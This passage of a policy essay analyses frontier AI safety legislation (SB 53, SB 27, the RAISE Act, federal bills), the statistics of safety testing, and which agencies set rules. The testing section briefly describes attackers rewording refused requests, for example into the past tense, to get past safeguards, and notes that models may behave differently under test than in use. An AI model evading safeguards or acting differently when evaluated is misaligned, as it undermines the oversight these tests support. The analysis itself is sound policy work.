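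Under the publish-and-follow clause, a company could promise in its plan to run "appropriate" tests and let its chief executive make the final decision on release. Skipping the tests would be a violation, but the company could run them, get an alarming result and release the model anyway without departing from its plan.

A drafter can use more than one of these. The Department of Agriculture set limits for Salmonella and E. coli alongside its planning rule, so that a plant with a good plan would still fall short if its meat was contaminated. In 2001 a federal appeals court held that the Salmonella limits exceeded the department's authority, partly because they counted contamination that was on the meat before it reached the plant. An AI test limit could cause a similar dispute if a company built its product on another developer's model.

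### The clauses legislators have written

| Clause | Who settles its content | What it attaches to |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed): take reasonable care | A court, case by case | The developer's precautions |
| RAISE Act as first passed: no release at "unreasonable risk" | A court, case by case | The danger from the released model |
| SB 53: publish a framework and comply with it | The developer, when it writes the framework | The developer's management of risk |
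| SB 27: cap on computing power for research | The legislature, which has not yet chosen the percentage | The way the developer does research |
| SB 27: delay before internal use of a new model | The legislature, which has not yet chosen the period | The way the developer does research |

The clauses from SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act both depend on what is reasonable, but they could produce opposite results. A developer could take every precaution known to the field and still end up with a dangerous model, because no known precaution is good enough. It would have taken reasonable care, but releasing the model would violate a ban on unreasonable risk. A careless developer whose model turns out to be harmless would breach the duty of care but not the ban. For irreversible harms the ban seems the better wording, because it forbids release when nobody yet knows how to make the model safe enough.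 It is also much more frightening for a company, which could do everything right and still break the law. The amendments of March 2026 removed New York's ban.

Besides requiring reasonable care, SB 1047 contained deployment prohibitions and mandatory audits, as Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* notes. It also would have required developers to keep the technical ability to shut a model down. A 2025 version of SB 53 would only have required them to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. A developer without that ability would have violated SB 1047 but could have complied with that version of SB 53 by admitting it. The list of framework topics in the enacted version of SB 53 doesn't mention shutdown.

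### SB 27's limits on research

California's newest proposal is at the other end of the scale from "reasonable care". Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026, with state Attorney General Rob Bonta as a co-sponsor, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Unlike the biological-weapon rule, the bill responds to a worry that companies will use AI to build better AI so quickly that nobody can control the results, and it tries to slow that process.

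From 1 April 2027, the bill would limit the largest developers to using a fixed percentage of their computing power for frontier AI research, which includes training runs, experiments and running AI agents that do research. The bill would also delay some uses of each new frontier model. For a set period after the last change to a model's weights, the developer could train it, test it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security work, but could not use it to automate frontier research or use its output to materially improve how the developer designs and trains frontier models. Lifland and colleagues, who support the bill, report that both the percentage and the period are still blank.

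Suppose the legislature set the cap at 40%. A developer with a million identical chips could use 400,000 of them for research, and if it bought another million, it could use 800,000. Because the cap limits only the share of computing power that goes to research, a company that grows fast enough can still do more research each year. Lifland and colleagues nevertheless expect the cap to have a strong immediate effect, and data centres do take time to build.

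The cap also depends on how developers count, because the bill counts operations but lets each developer choose how to measure them. Lifland and colleagues warn that a company could pick the method, and the assignment of chips to tasks, that makes its research share look smallest. Companies with a wider mix of chips would have more room to do this. Independent verification of the published figures would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap takes effect.

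Suppose the delay is 90 days and a developer finishes a model on 1 June. Its researchers could start using the model on 30 August. If the developer retrained it on 15 August to correct a safety flaw, the weights would change and the 90 days would presumably start again. The developer might then be tempted to give customers the corrected version and keep the flawed one for its own research. The legislature could prevent this fairly easily with an exception for safety fixes.

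The wording of the delay is also open-ended in places. For example, if an engineer asks a new model to find a bug in the software that prepares training data, it is unclear whether the answer would "materially improve" the training process. Lifland and colleagues like the definition but think it may need to be more specific before anyone can enforce it. Many apparently bright-line rules set an exact number but still require somebody to decide what counts toward it.

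Mowshowitz endorses the bill but would not have done so a year ago, for fear that the state would implement it poorly or too aggressively. He also relays one OpenAI employee's worry about caps set as a share of computing power. Lifland and colleagues instead fear that the bill could come too late, since they expect AI to outperform the best human researchers during 2027. They think it might buy about a year, on a quite optimistic estimate. On that timetable a bright-line rule has a clear advantage over reasonable care, because no court could decide a case quickly enough to matter. Choosing good numbers is the difficult and expensive part, in Kaplow's terms, and the legislature has yet to do it. The bill lets the state's Office of Emergency Services add other limits from July 2027, which would help if the first numbers turn out to be wrong.

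### Can a company comply with a weak plan?

SB 53 uses the publish-and-follow approach. According to the enacted text in AGORA, a large developer's framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including the capability thresholds it uses, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, and the security of its model weights. The developer must review the framework at least once a year.

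The campaign group ARI objects that SB 53 sets no minimum for what the framework promises, so a company could in effect announce that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks because it considers them unimportant. ARI also points out that a company can abandon a promise by publishing a new version of the framework, and that the law does not require a company to act if it discovers a catastrophic risk in a model already on the market. Stanford Law School's analysis similarly criticizes the result as mere "disclosure of intentions".

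ARI's example is probably slightly exaggerated. The act defines a framework as documented "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a court could well find that a page declaring the company's lack of interest contains no protocols. But a weak protocol would satisfy the definition. The rule on changes is also loose. A developer that materially alters its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. On a literal reading, it could weaken a promise, release a model the next day, and publish the change and its justification weeks later.

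Coglianese and Lazer give an economic reason to expect weak plans. In one of their examples, a company sees a 10% chance that studying its operations will reveal a way to save $1 million. It also sees a 10% chance that the study will reveal a measure that helps only the public, which the regulator will then force it to adopt at a cost of $2 million. The expected value of the study is

0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million = −$100,000

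so the company prefers not to look. Without the regulator, the same study would have been worth $100,000 before its own cost. A duty to follow one's own plan can thus discourage honest planning, unless somebody also checks the quality of the plan. Under SB 53 a developer has an even easier way out, because it can do the study and leave the expensive promise out of its framework.

Food regulators have had trouble checking the safety plans they require. Three years after the Food and Drug Administration began to require plans from fish processors, most still had plans that broke the agency's rules. Its inspectors came once a year, and in about half the visits the production line they had chosen wasn't running, so they could only read the paperwork. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant all the time, but they could judge only whether a plant was following its plan,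 not whether the plan was any good. Officials at two of the department's largest offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans.

SB 53's defenders reasonably reply that the act turned voluntary commitments into what Brookings describes as a statutory system with concrete duties and penalties. Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*, adds that the act formalises what developers such as Anthropic were already doing and extends it to companies like xAI that had published much less. The act also prohibits a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

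Another part of the reply is that the field is immature. According to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, experts have not yet agreed on standards for dangerous model behaviour, so a law that requires disclosure leaves room to experiment and gives legislators the information to write better rules later. A compulsory minimum written in 2025 might well have prescribed the wrong thing. But Reason Foundation also worries about empty paperwork, because large developers must send the state regular summaries of their internal risk assessments even when nothing has changed.

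SB 53 has one advantage over the Massachusetts chemicals law because developers must publish their frameworks. Anyone can compare two developers' frameworks and embarrass the company whose promises are weaker, though developers may black out trade secrets and security details. Embarrassment works best on companies that care about their reputation for safety, which are the ones that needed the law least. The defenders are right that SB 53 improves on voluntary promises, but this does not answer ARI's point about companies that promise little.

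### Starting with principles and adding rules

Schuett and colleagues offer a way to keep the flexibility without accepting weak plans. They recommend that governments start with broad principles, for instance that developers must reduce the risks from their models to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent third parties would closely monitor how companies comply and correct them where necessary, and some officials might work permanently in the developers' offices. Meanwhile, governments would urgently build their own expertise and replace more of the principles with specific rules as good practice emerges.

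Schuett and colleagues think the law can set detailed rules sooner for some requirements than for others. In their view, a government can already specify what information developers must report, because that task is well understood. They think methods for preventing misuse are changing too quickly for that, so the law should describe them only in general terms. They apply the same caution to voluntary standards.

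Their proposal depends on seven assumptions:

- The risks are poorly understood and change quickly.
- Many safety practices are still at an early stage.
- Developers are best placed to invent better ones.
- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
- Regulators lack expertise and information.
- Regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules.
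- Developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

Schuett and colleagues accept that someone who rejects these assumptions may prefer more rules from the start. The last assumption seems safe for companies with billions of dollars and large legal departments, but less so for a small laboratory that crosses a compute threshold. They acknowledge that the assumption about incentives could support either approach. A company that puts profit first may exploit a vague principle, but it may also treat a precise rule as a box to tick.

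The assumption about judging practices is the most doubtful. Assessing a safety plan is surely easier than writing the ideal one, but the meat inspectors typically did not know enough about microbial contamination or how to evaluate a plan to do even that. An AI regulator without specialists would be in the same position, though it would have very few plans to read. Coglianese and Lazer found that the number of sites largely determines whether a government can afford to approve plans in advance, and the American chemical-safety rules they studied covered more than 25,000 facilities. Frontier AI has a handful of developers, so a small team of well-paid experts could examine every framework in detail.

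SB 53 has the flexibility in this proposal but lacks most of the supervision. It also lacks the broad principle, since no clause requires a developer to reduce its risks to an acceptable level. The closest it comes is in the opening findings, where the legislature observes that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but such findings create no duty.

AB 1, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on the same day as SB 27, would add some of the missing supervision. Mowshowitz summarises it as SB 53 with embedded evaluators, real enforcement and a lower compute threshold of 10^25 operations. The bill would also treat self-improving AI systems as a catastrophic risk, so developers' frameworks would have to cover them.

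## What safety tests can and cannot show

The evaluators AB 1 would place inside AI companies could check whether a developer had followed its own testing plan. But they would need a sound test to judge whether a model was safe to release, and so would anyone enforcing a law that makes release depend on a test result. No existing test for the catastrophic risks covered by the state laws does everything such a law would require.

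### What a usable test needs

The invented test limit above allows novices with a model to do at most 20% better than novices with a search engine. Despite the precise number, a court could not enforce this limit until somebody had defined the hazard. "Help with a biological weapon" might mean that an untrained person learns to grow a common bacterium, or that an experienced microbiologist gets past a problem that had stopped the work. A model that is useless to the novice could still be very valuable to the microbiologist.

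The method also has to be repeatable, so that two laboratories testing the same model get about the same result. The instructions would have to specify who counts as a novice, how long participants get, which tools the model may use and whether its safeguards are on. The wording of questions matters too, because small changes can alter a language model's answer.

A test score must also be informative about real harm. Researchers call this construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers. A virology quiz could mislead in a similar way if the hard part of making a weapon is handling the material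 rather than knowing the facts. In the AI evaluation framework *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), evaluators state their claim before they ask what evidence would support it.

Finally, somebody has to justify the pass mark. Suppose that 100 people a year tried to make a weapon, that one attempt in 1,000 succeeded without AI, and that a model scoring exactly 20% raised the chance of success by a fifth. The model would add one successful attack every 50 years on average. The number of attempts, the success rate and the model's effect are invented here, and scientists would have to supply real estimates. Those estimates can inform the decision about whether the added risk is acceptable, but they can't settle it, because it is a political question.

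### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a developer wants to show that its safeguards rarely fail. It sends the model n dangerous requests, and the model refuses every one. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

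For small p, the natural logarithm of (1 − p) is about −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so

p ≈ 3 / n

After 300 clean trials, the developer can claim only that the failure rate is below about 1%. To show a rate under 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 clean trials. If the model fails once, it needs about 47,000 trials in total.

Software can send that many requests fairly cheaply, but experiments on people are much harder to scale. Imagine a trial with 50 novices in each group, in which ten people in each group finish the laboratory exercise. The model seems to make no difference, but the 95% margin of error on the difference is

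1.96 × √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 50) ≈ 0.16

or 16 percentage points either way. The model could be nearly doubling the success rate and the trial might miss it. Narrowing the margin to two points would take about 3,000 people in each group.

The 3/n formula also holds only if the trials are independent and resemble the requests the model will get in use. If a developer produces its 30,000 requests by rewording 100 questions, a model that refuses one version will probably refuse most of the others. In the worst case the developer has only 100 independent trials, and the upper bound is 3%.

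Attackers who adapt break the assumption that attempts are independent. After a refusal, they can study the model's response, reword the request, split it into harmless-looking steps or try another language, so each attempt depends on the ones before it. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, even an attacker who learned nothing would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once in 10,000 independent attempts. One who learns may need far fewer. After the first success, the attacker can reuse the method or post it online, and the failure rate for that method is then close to 100%. Some methods are as simple as putting a harmful request in the past tense, which researchers have used to get past safety training, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*.

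A long series of tests without a failure is still decent evidence about how a system will behave with ordinary users. A developer learns more about its resistance to attackers by paying skilled people to try to break the safeguards and recording how long they take. If a good team hasn't succeeded after 500 hours, the safeguards can probably withstand that much effort from people of that skill, but no formula converts the 500 hours into a probability that the next team will fail too.

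### The quality of current tests

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method, for language models. They used keywords and a language model to filter more than 46,000 articles from leading AI conferences, and 29 experts read those that remained. About 78% of the 445 articles defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no agreed meaning, yet a legislator might well put the word in a bill.

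Only 53% of the articles gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In a list of open questions, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, also notes that some published results omit error bars and that many evaluations lack a human baseline. Without a baseline such as the search-engine group, nobody can tell how much of the novices' success is due to the model.

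The review covers academic benchmarks up to 2024, most of which had nothing to do with weapons, and its reviewers agreed with one another only moderately. A government laboratory with more money and a narrower question could do better. But most of these faults would matter more in law than in a conference paper, because a test result could block a company's product launch.

Bengio and colleagues, whose report drew on more than 100 experts and on evidence published before December 2025, find that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. They call this the "evaluation gap". In one study they cite, researchers fine-tuned models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as the more reliable versions. Models may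 also behave differently in a test than in use. Mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, but Bengio and colleagues conclude that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour.

### When the result is inconclusive

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards, although it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. The company's policy requires these safeguards if a model reaches a set level of dangerous capability, or if the company has not determined that the model is far enough below that level. Anthropic had been able to rule out the need for them with its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but the result for Opus 4 was unclear.

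The safeguards included classifiers, separate programs that screened requests and replies in real time for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company also used more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights, including early limits on how fast data could leave its systems. It expected people to find new ways around the safeguards and planned to keep updating them. Bengio and colleagues report that several other developers added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices.

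A legislature can copy the structure of this policy without knowing the right pass mark. Compare two invented clauses:

- A developer must not release a model without the listed safeguards if testing shows that it gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon.
- A developer must not release a model without the listed safeguards unless testing shows that it does not give novices such help.

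A developer benefits from a weak test under the clause with "if", because it can run the trial with 50 novices in each group, find no clear difference and release the model without safeguards. The same trial is not enough under the clause with "unless", so a developer that wants to avoid the safeguards has to pay for a better one.

The "unless" clause would require safeguards on some harmless models, and Anthropic acknowledged that its classifiers might occasionally block legitimate questions. Like the screening clause above, it could amount to a ban on open-weight models. Someone would also have to decide how much evidence is enough, since no trial can prove that a model gives no help at all. Anthropic made that judgment about its own product, and a less cautious company could have decided from the same results that its model was far enough below the threshold. Still, when the possible harm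 is irreversible, the developer seems the right party to bear the burden of an uncertain test.

### What the technical standards contain

A technical standard could supply the missing test and its pass mark, but the main documents from NIST and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) only describe ways to test models or manage risks. They are more like the meat plants' hazard plans than the limits on Salmonella.

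Much of the American guidance comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests advanced models. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, lists ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents might act outside their instructions during training or testing, such as monitoring the agents and notifying the government of incidents. It uses a new name for the centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

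The most relevant document on benchmarks is AI 800-2, a January draft that covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced the draft, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". In AI 800-3, a companion publication on the statistics, NIST analysed 22 language models on three benchmarks to estimate "generalized accuracy", which is accuracy on the wider population of questions that a benchmark is meant to represent. ExecutiveGov reports that this can differ from a model's score on the benchmark's own questions. A safety law needs the wider estimate because attackers won't limit themselves to the test questions.

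The closest match to the biological-weapon rule is NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" stands for super intelligence and here means AI. The draft covers how to measure "uplift", which is how much a model's help improves what people can do. NIST published it on 24 November and is taking comments until 22 February, so legislators who refer to it in a bill this winter would have to guess what the final version will contain.

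Another draft, AI 200-2, helps organisations build their own evaluations instead of using one-size-fits-all tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). That may suit a hospital choosing software, but a regulator comparing developers would want to give them all the same test.

The international work has a similar gap. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (UK AISI, 2026) describes the first guidance from NAAIMES, a network of government AI institutes whose ten members include the United States, Britain and the European Union. The guidance, finished in July (NAAIMES, 2026), does not cover the interpretation of results, attempts to break safeguards, or tests of AI agents. A pass mark is an interpretation of a result, so the network has not yet started work on pass marks, the part a legislature would most like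 to borrow.

ISO/IEC 42001 is a finished standard, but it applies to the organisation, not the model, so a developer could earn a certificate honestly and still release a dangerous model. ISO describes the standard's approach as "risk-based" and "process-oriented", and TÜV NORD, a certification company, contrasts it with standards that specify how to design an individual AI system. A company has to assess risks, monitor performance, audit itself and hold management reviews. Another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that issue the certificates (iTeh Standards, *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, 2025).

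| Document | Status | What it sets |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-2 | Draft, January 2026 | A process for running and reporting benchmark tests |
| AI 800-3 | Published 2026 | Statistical methods, with no pass mark |
| AI 200-2 | Draft, August 2026 | A process for designing one's own evaluation |
| Incident practices from NIST, NSA and CISA | Published October 2026 | A voluntary process for preventing and handling incidents |
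| Uplift draft (SP 2400-801) | Draft, November 2026 | Proposed practices for measuring uplift |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published 2023 | A process for managing AI in an organisation |

### Wait for better tests, or legislate now?

One possible conclusion is that legislatures should wait before writing safety tests into law. A bad test in a statute could do more harm than no test, because companies would train their models to pass it and the public would take the result as an official assurance of safety. Such a test might also be hard to recognize as bad. GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards* describes a NIST report on evaluating whether AI standards achieve their goals, and notes that such standards often lack clear metrics.

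The opposite conclusion is that developers will not run good tests until the law creates a demand for them. At a hypothetical $2,000 per participant, the trial with 3,000 people in each group would cost $12 million. A developer that paid for it voluntarily would launch later than a rival that skipped it, and might get bad results. If the law required strong evidence before a company could leave out costly safeguards, the trial might be worth the $12 million.

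Bengio and colleagues call this choice the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting may leave society exposed. They say China, the European Union and the United States have begun to use measures that produce evidence, including safety evaluations, disclosure rules and incident reporting. These measures are too new for anyone to know how useful they will be.

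There is a strong case for waiting before putting a numerical pass mark in a statute, but a much weaker one for delaying a duty to test and report. A legislature doesn't need better science to require that developers publish a margin of error and compare their results with a human baseline. Those two requirements would improve on much of the published work. Without them, demand for tests could produce a market in cheap ones that everybody passes.

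Outsiders also need to see how evaluators reached their results, or they can't find the mistakes. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the Trump administration declined to produce key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them. Some secrecy is reasonable, because published questions about weapons could help attackers and would let developers train for the test. But evaluators can keep the questions secret and still publish the design, sample size and margin of error. NIST plans to withhold test data from developers in a voluntary programme, although the programme starts with image analysis in fields such as genomics and public safety (Defense One, 2026).

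A statute could require testing now, require safeguards by default when the results are unclear, and postpone setting a pass mark until the measurements can support one. It would have to name a body to set the pass mark and give that body a deadline, or the temporary default could last for years.

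## Which public body writes the detailed rules

A legislature that delegates a decision, such as the pass mark for a weapons test, has to choose which body will make it and describe that body's powers in the statute. New York has delegated some of the detail to its financial regulator, while California has so far kept most binding changes for its legislature. The three federal proposals would all use the Commerce Department but give it quite different powers.

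### From statute to final rule

Suppose Congress passed this invented clause:

> Within one year, the agency must specify by rule how developers test whether a model gives novices help with a biological weapon, and the result above which a developer must not release the model.

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 would normally require the agency to publish a draft rule, take comments and explain the number it finally chose. Its staff would start by collecting evidence. If the rule was important enough, they would also estimate its costs and benefits and send the draft to a White House office, which normally has up to 90 days to review it.

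The agency would then publish the draft and invite comments, often for 30 to 60 days. A developer might argue that the test counts textbook knowledge as help. A virologist might point out that the exercise skips the hardest laboratory step. The agency would have to answer their significant points, even if it disagreed, because a court can strike down a rule that ignores them.

The agency publishes the final rule with a statement of its reasons. A major federal rule generally cannot take effect for 60 days, which gives Congress time to consider overturning it. Companies can also challenge the rule in court, where the judge may ask whether the agency followed the required procedure, whether its evidence supports the rule, and whether Congress gave it the power to make the rule. State agencies follow broadly similar steps under their own procedural laws.

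### Why Congress has to name the powers

The Supreme Court's *Chevron* decision of 1984 gave federal agencies an advantage when companies challenged their powers, because judges had to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), holding that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. Herring fishermen had challenged a rule that made them pay for the observers who monitored their catch. The statute let the agency put observers on boats, but it did not say that herring boats had to pay for them.

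An AI law could easily lead to the same dispute. If the final SAFE AI Act didn't specify who pays for its embedded government evaluators and the agency billed the companies, a developer could make much the same argument as the fishermen. New York's legislators dealt with a similar question in advance. The RAISE Act charges large developers a share of the cost of running its disclosure programme, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*.

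After *Loper Bright*, Congress can still give an agency wide discretion if it does so openly. A statute can expressly let the agency define a term, or it can use a flexible word such as "reasonable", and a judge then checks that the agency stayed within its powers and reasoned properly. If Congress left "expert-level assistance" undefined, a court would ultimately decide what it means, but if Congress added "as the agency defines by rule", the court would mostly ask whether the agency's definition was a reasonable use of that power. Judges also still tend to defer to agencies on technical facts, such as how many novices a trial needs.

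The major questions doctrine adds a stricter test for the biggest decisions. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to exercise a power of vast economic and political significance. The Environmental Protection Agency had used a clause about the "best system of emission reduction" to push electricity production away from coal, and the Court held that the clause did not authorise this. An AI agency with a general instruction to "reduce catastrophic risk" would probably lose in court if it relied on that instruction to limit how fast the whole industry could develop new models.

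Both decisions push drafters to list an agency's powers. But a list covers only the dangers people thought of when they wrote it. A drafter in 2023, for example, might well have left out limits on AI that does AI research, which several bills now include. It seems sensible to name every large power and use flexible wording for the technical detail, where a judge is less likely to see a major question. These doctrines apply to federal agencies. State courts have their own, so a challenge to a New York rule would mostly depend on New York law.

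### What the states have tried

Under California's failed SB 1047, the Government Operations Agency would have written the regulations, and a separate Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve them before they took effect, according to the California Legislature's digest. The bill reserved seats on the board for the AI industry and the open-source community, alongside experts in weapons and AI safety. Requiring a second approval makes it harder for one badly run agency to impose a bad rule, but it also gives opponents another chance to block a good one.

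SB 53 delegates less because legislators dropped the Attorney General's power to adjust who was covered. Under the July 2025 version, the Attorney General would have held that power and also enforced the law (Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025), and a prosecutor who can widen the group of possible defendants is bound to make companies nervous. In place of that power, the Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations, which it must base on technological developments, international standards and input from interested groups, according to the Governor of California's (2025) announcement.

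Two other bodies have roles under SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, and the Attorney General seeks penalties. None of the three can tell a developer how safe its models must be.

New York's Department of Financial Services has more power. Although it normally supervises banks and insurers, not AI developers, it has experience with technical rules, having enforced detailed cybersecurity requirements for those companies since 2017. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the department can consider additional reporting or publication requirements to advance the RAISE Act's aims. For instance, it could probably require developers to publish the margins of error in their tests. It would have a much weaker case for banning the release of a model that did badly, because lawmakers removed that kind of ban when they amended the act.

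### California's November recommendations

In September 2026 Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules. The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, including a "kill switch" (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The Government Operations Agency then wrote a report with advice from the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, and the governor's office released it on 18 November.

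According to a release from the Governor of California, the report recommends that "the state, not companies themselves" set baseline standards for all AI companies. Companies would also have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state would gain the power to cap recursive self-improvement, which the release describes as an AI model designing its own successor without human input, and to order a shutdown in an emergency.

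This is a large change from SB 53, under which each developer decides what to promise in its own framework. But the report is only advice, and the state would need a statute to impose standards on private companies. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside audits of AI companies, urged Newsom to call a special session or use the powers he already has.

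Legislators would still have to choose the body that sets the standards. The Government Operations Agency is an obvious candidate, because from 1 January it will run a new voluntary scheme for independent verification organisations under another law, SB 813. The California State Senate says the scheme includes working groups to help identify AI safety standards. Those groups could give the state a first draft, although a standard that suits volunteers may be too weak or too vague to impose on everyone.

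A new, separate commission could also write the rules. The proposed ballot measure with the long list of company-size tests would create a California AI Safety Commission, which the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) describes as an independent state entity with authority to regulate frontier AI companies. A new commission could hire specialists without fitting them into an existing department, but it would take longer to start than an agency that already has offices and lawyers.

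### What the federal bills would delegate

The Great American AI Act, the June draft behind the FRONTIER Act, would have let the Commerce Secretary set "minimum quality standards" by rule, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The version that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July is more specific. It would require a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write three sets of rules, each within 180 days, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The rules would cover the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, the licensing of independent verifiers, and the changes to a model or framework that trigger new duties.

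The rules on frameworks would address the main weakness of SB 53, because a framework with little substance would no longer satisfy the law. However, a minimum standard for the framework doesn't specify how safe the model has to be. Hashim and colleagues still describe the revised bill as the least prescriptive of the three.

In the July text, much of that judgment would fall to the independent verifiers. They would assess whether the very largest developers achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is worth $200 billion to the economy and has a 10% chance of causing a $50 billion disaster. The expected loss is

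0.1 × $50 billion = $5 billion

so on a simple reading the model passes easily. These numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on the method of weighing benefits against risks. If neither Congress nor the Under Secretary specified a method, private verifiers would in effect write this part of the law themselves, one assessment at a time.

The July bill also did little to create the office that would do all this work, according to the LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a Bureau of AI blog post for corporate risk managers, reports that the November revision would add an Office of AI Security.

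The SAFE AI Act would delegate much more. Its sponsors call it "built to adapt as the technology changes" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft would require models to meet government safety standards and would let CAISI limit the pace of development. Hashim and colleagues quote a clause under which CAISI could make companies "specify ... and adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to developing frontier models. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight" at levels it specifies. They conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

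The major questions doctrine calls for an express clause like this, which would put CAISI in a far stronger position than a general instruction to keep AI safe. But if companies specify the bounds, CAISI needs a way to reject loose ones, and there is no agreed unit for capability growth. A model might improve by 5% on one test and 60% on another, and both figures depend on how hard the questions are. Limits on inputs such as computing power would be easier to enforce, but they would not restrict gains from better algorithms.

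The MONITOR Act would have a Commerce Department regulator approve each advanced model before its release. A licensing body can make policy through individual decisions, without writing many general rules. If it rejected one application because the developer had tested its safeguards for only 50 hours, other developers would learn from the decision and test for longer. This is quicker than rulemaking, but those other developers would get no chance to comment on a requirement they have to meet in practice.

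| Law or proposal | Who could set binding detail | What that body could set |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Government Operations Agency, with a board's approval | Regulations, including updates to coverage |
| SB 53 | The legislature, advised by the Department of Technology | Any change to the law |
| RAISE Act | Department of Financial Services | Rules under the act, including extra reporting duties |
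| California's November recommendations | "The state"; legislators would choose the body | Baseline safety standards and caps on self-improvement |
| SB 27 | The legislature; Office of Emergency Services from July 2027 | Research limits in the statute, with later additions |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Under Secretary of Commerce | Minimum contents of frameworks, rules for verifiers |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Commerce Department, including CAISI | Safety standards and limits on capability growth |
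| MONITOR Act | Commerce Department regulator | Evaluation requirements for a licence |

### Legislature, agency or industry

Companies know the most about their own models. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), gives this as the reason SB 53 trusts developers to design their own risk management while government bodies verify their claims. This is a good reason to make companies supply the evidence, but a weaker reason to let them decide how much risk is acceptable. A biologist at an AI company may know exactly how much a model helps someone build a weapon without having any special insight into how much help the public should tolerate.

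Legislators should decide how much risk is acceptable, because voters can remove them, but few could design a virology trial. An agency with enough specialists could do the technical work. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants experts at NIST to write "clear, transparent, measurable" standards and update them regularly, according to the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*. Her view will matter more in January, when Democrats take control of the committee.

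NIST would have to grow considerably to write the detailed rules. Congress's 2024 spending law provided up to $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute at NIST, which the Trump administration later renamed CAISI. The Great American AI Act draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, according to LawAI, but Congress would still have to provide the money separately. At an invented cost of $400,000 a year per specialist, including computing power and laboratory work, $10 million would pay for 25 people and $100 million for 250. Even the larger budget would be less than a tenth of what each company covered by California's SB 27 spends on frontier research.

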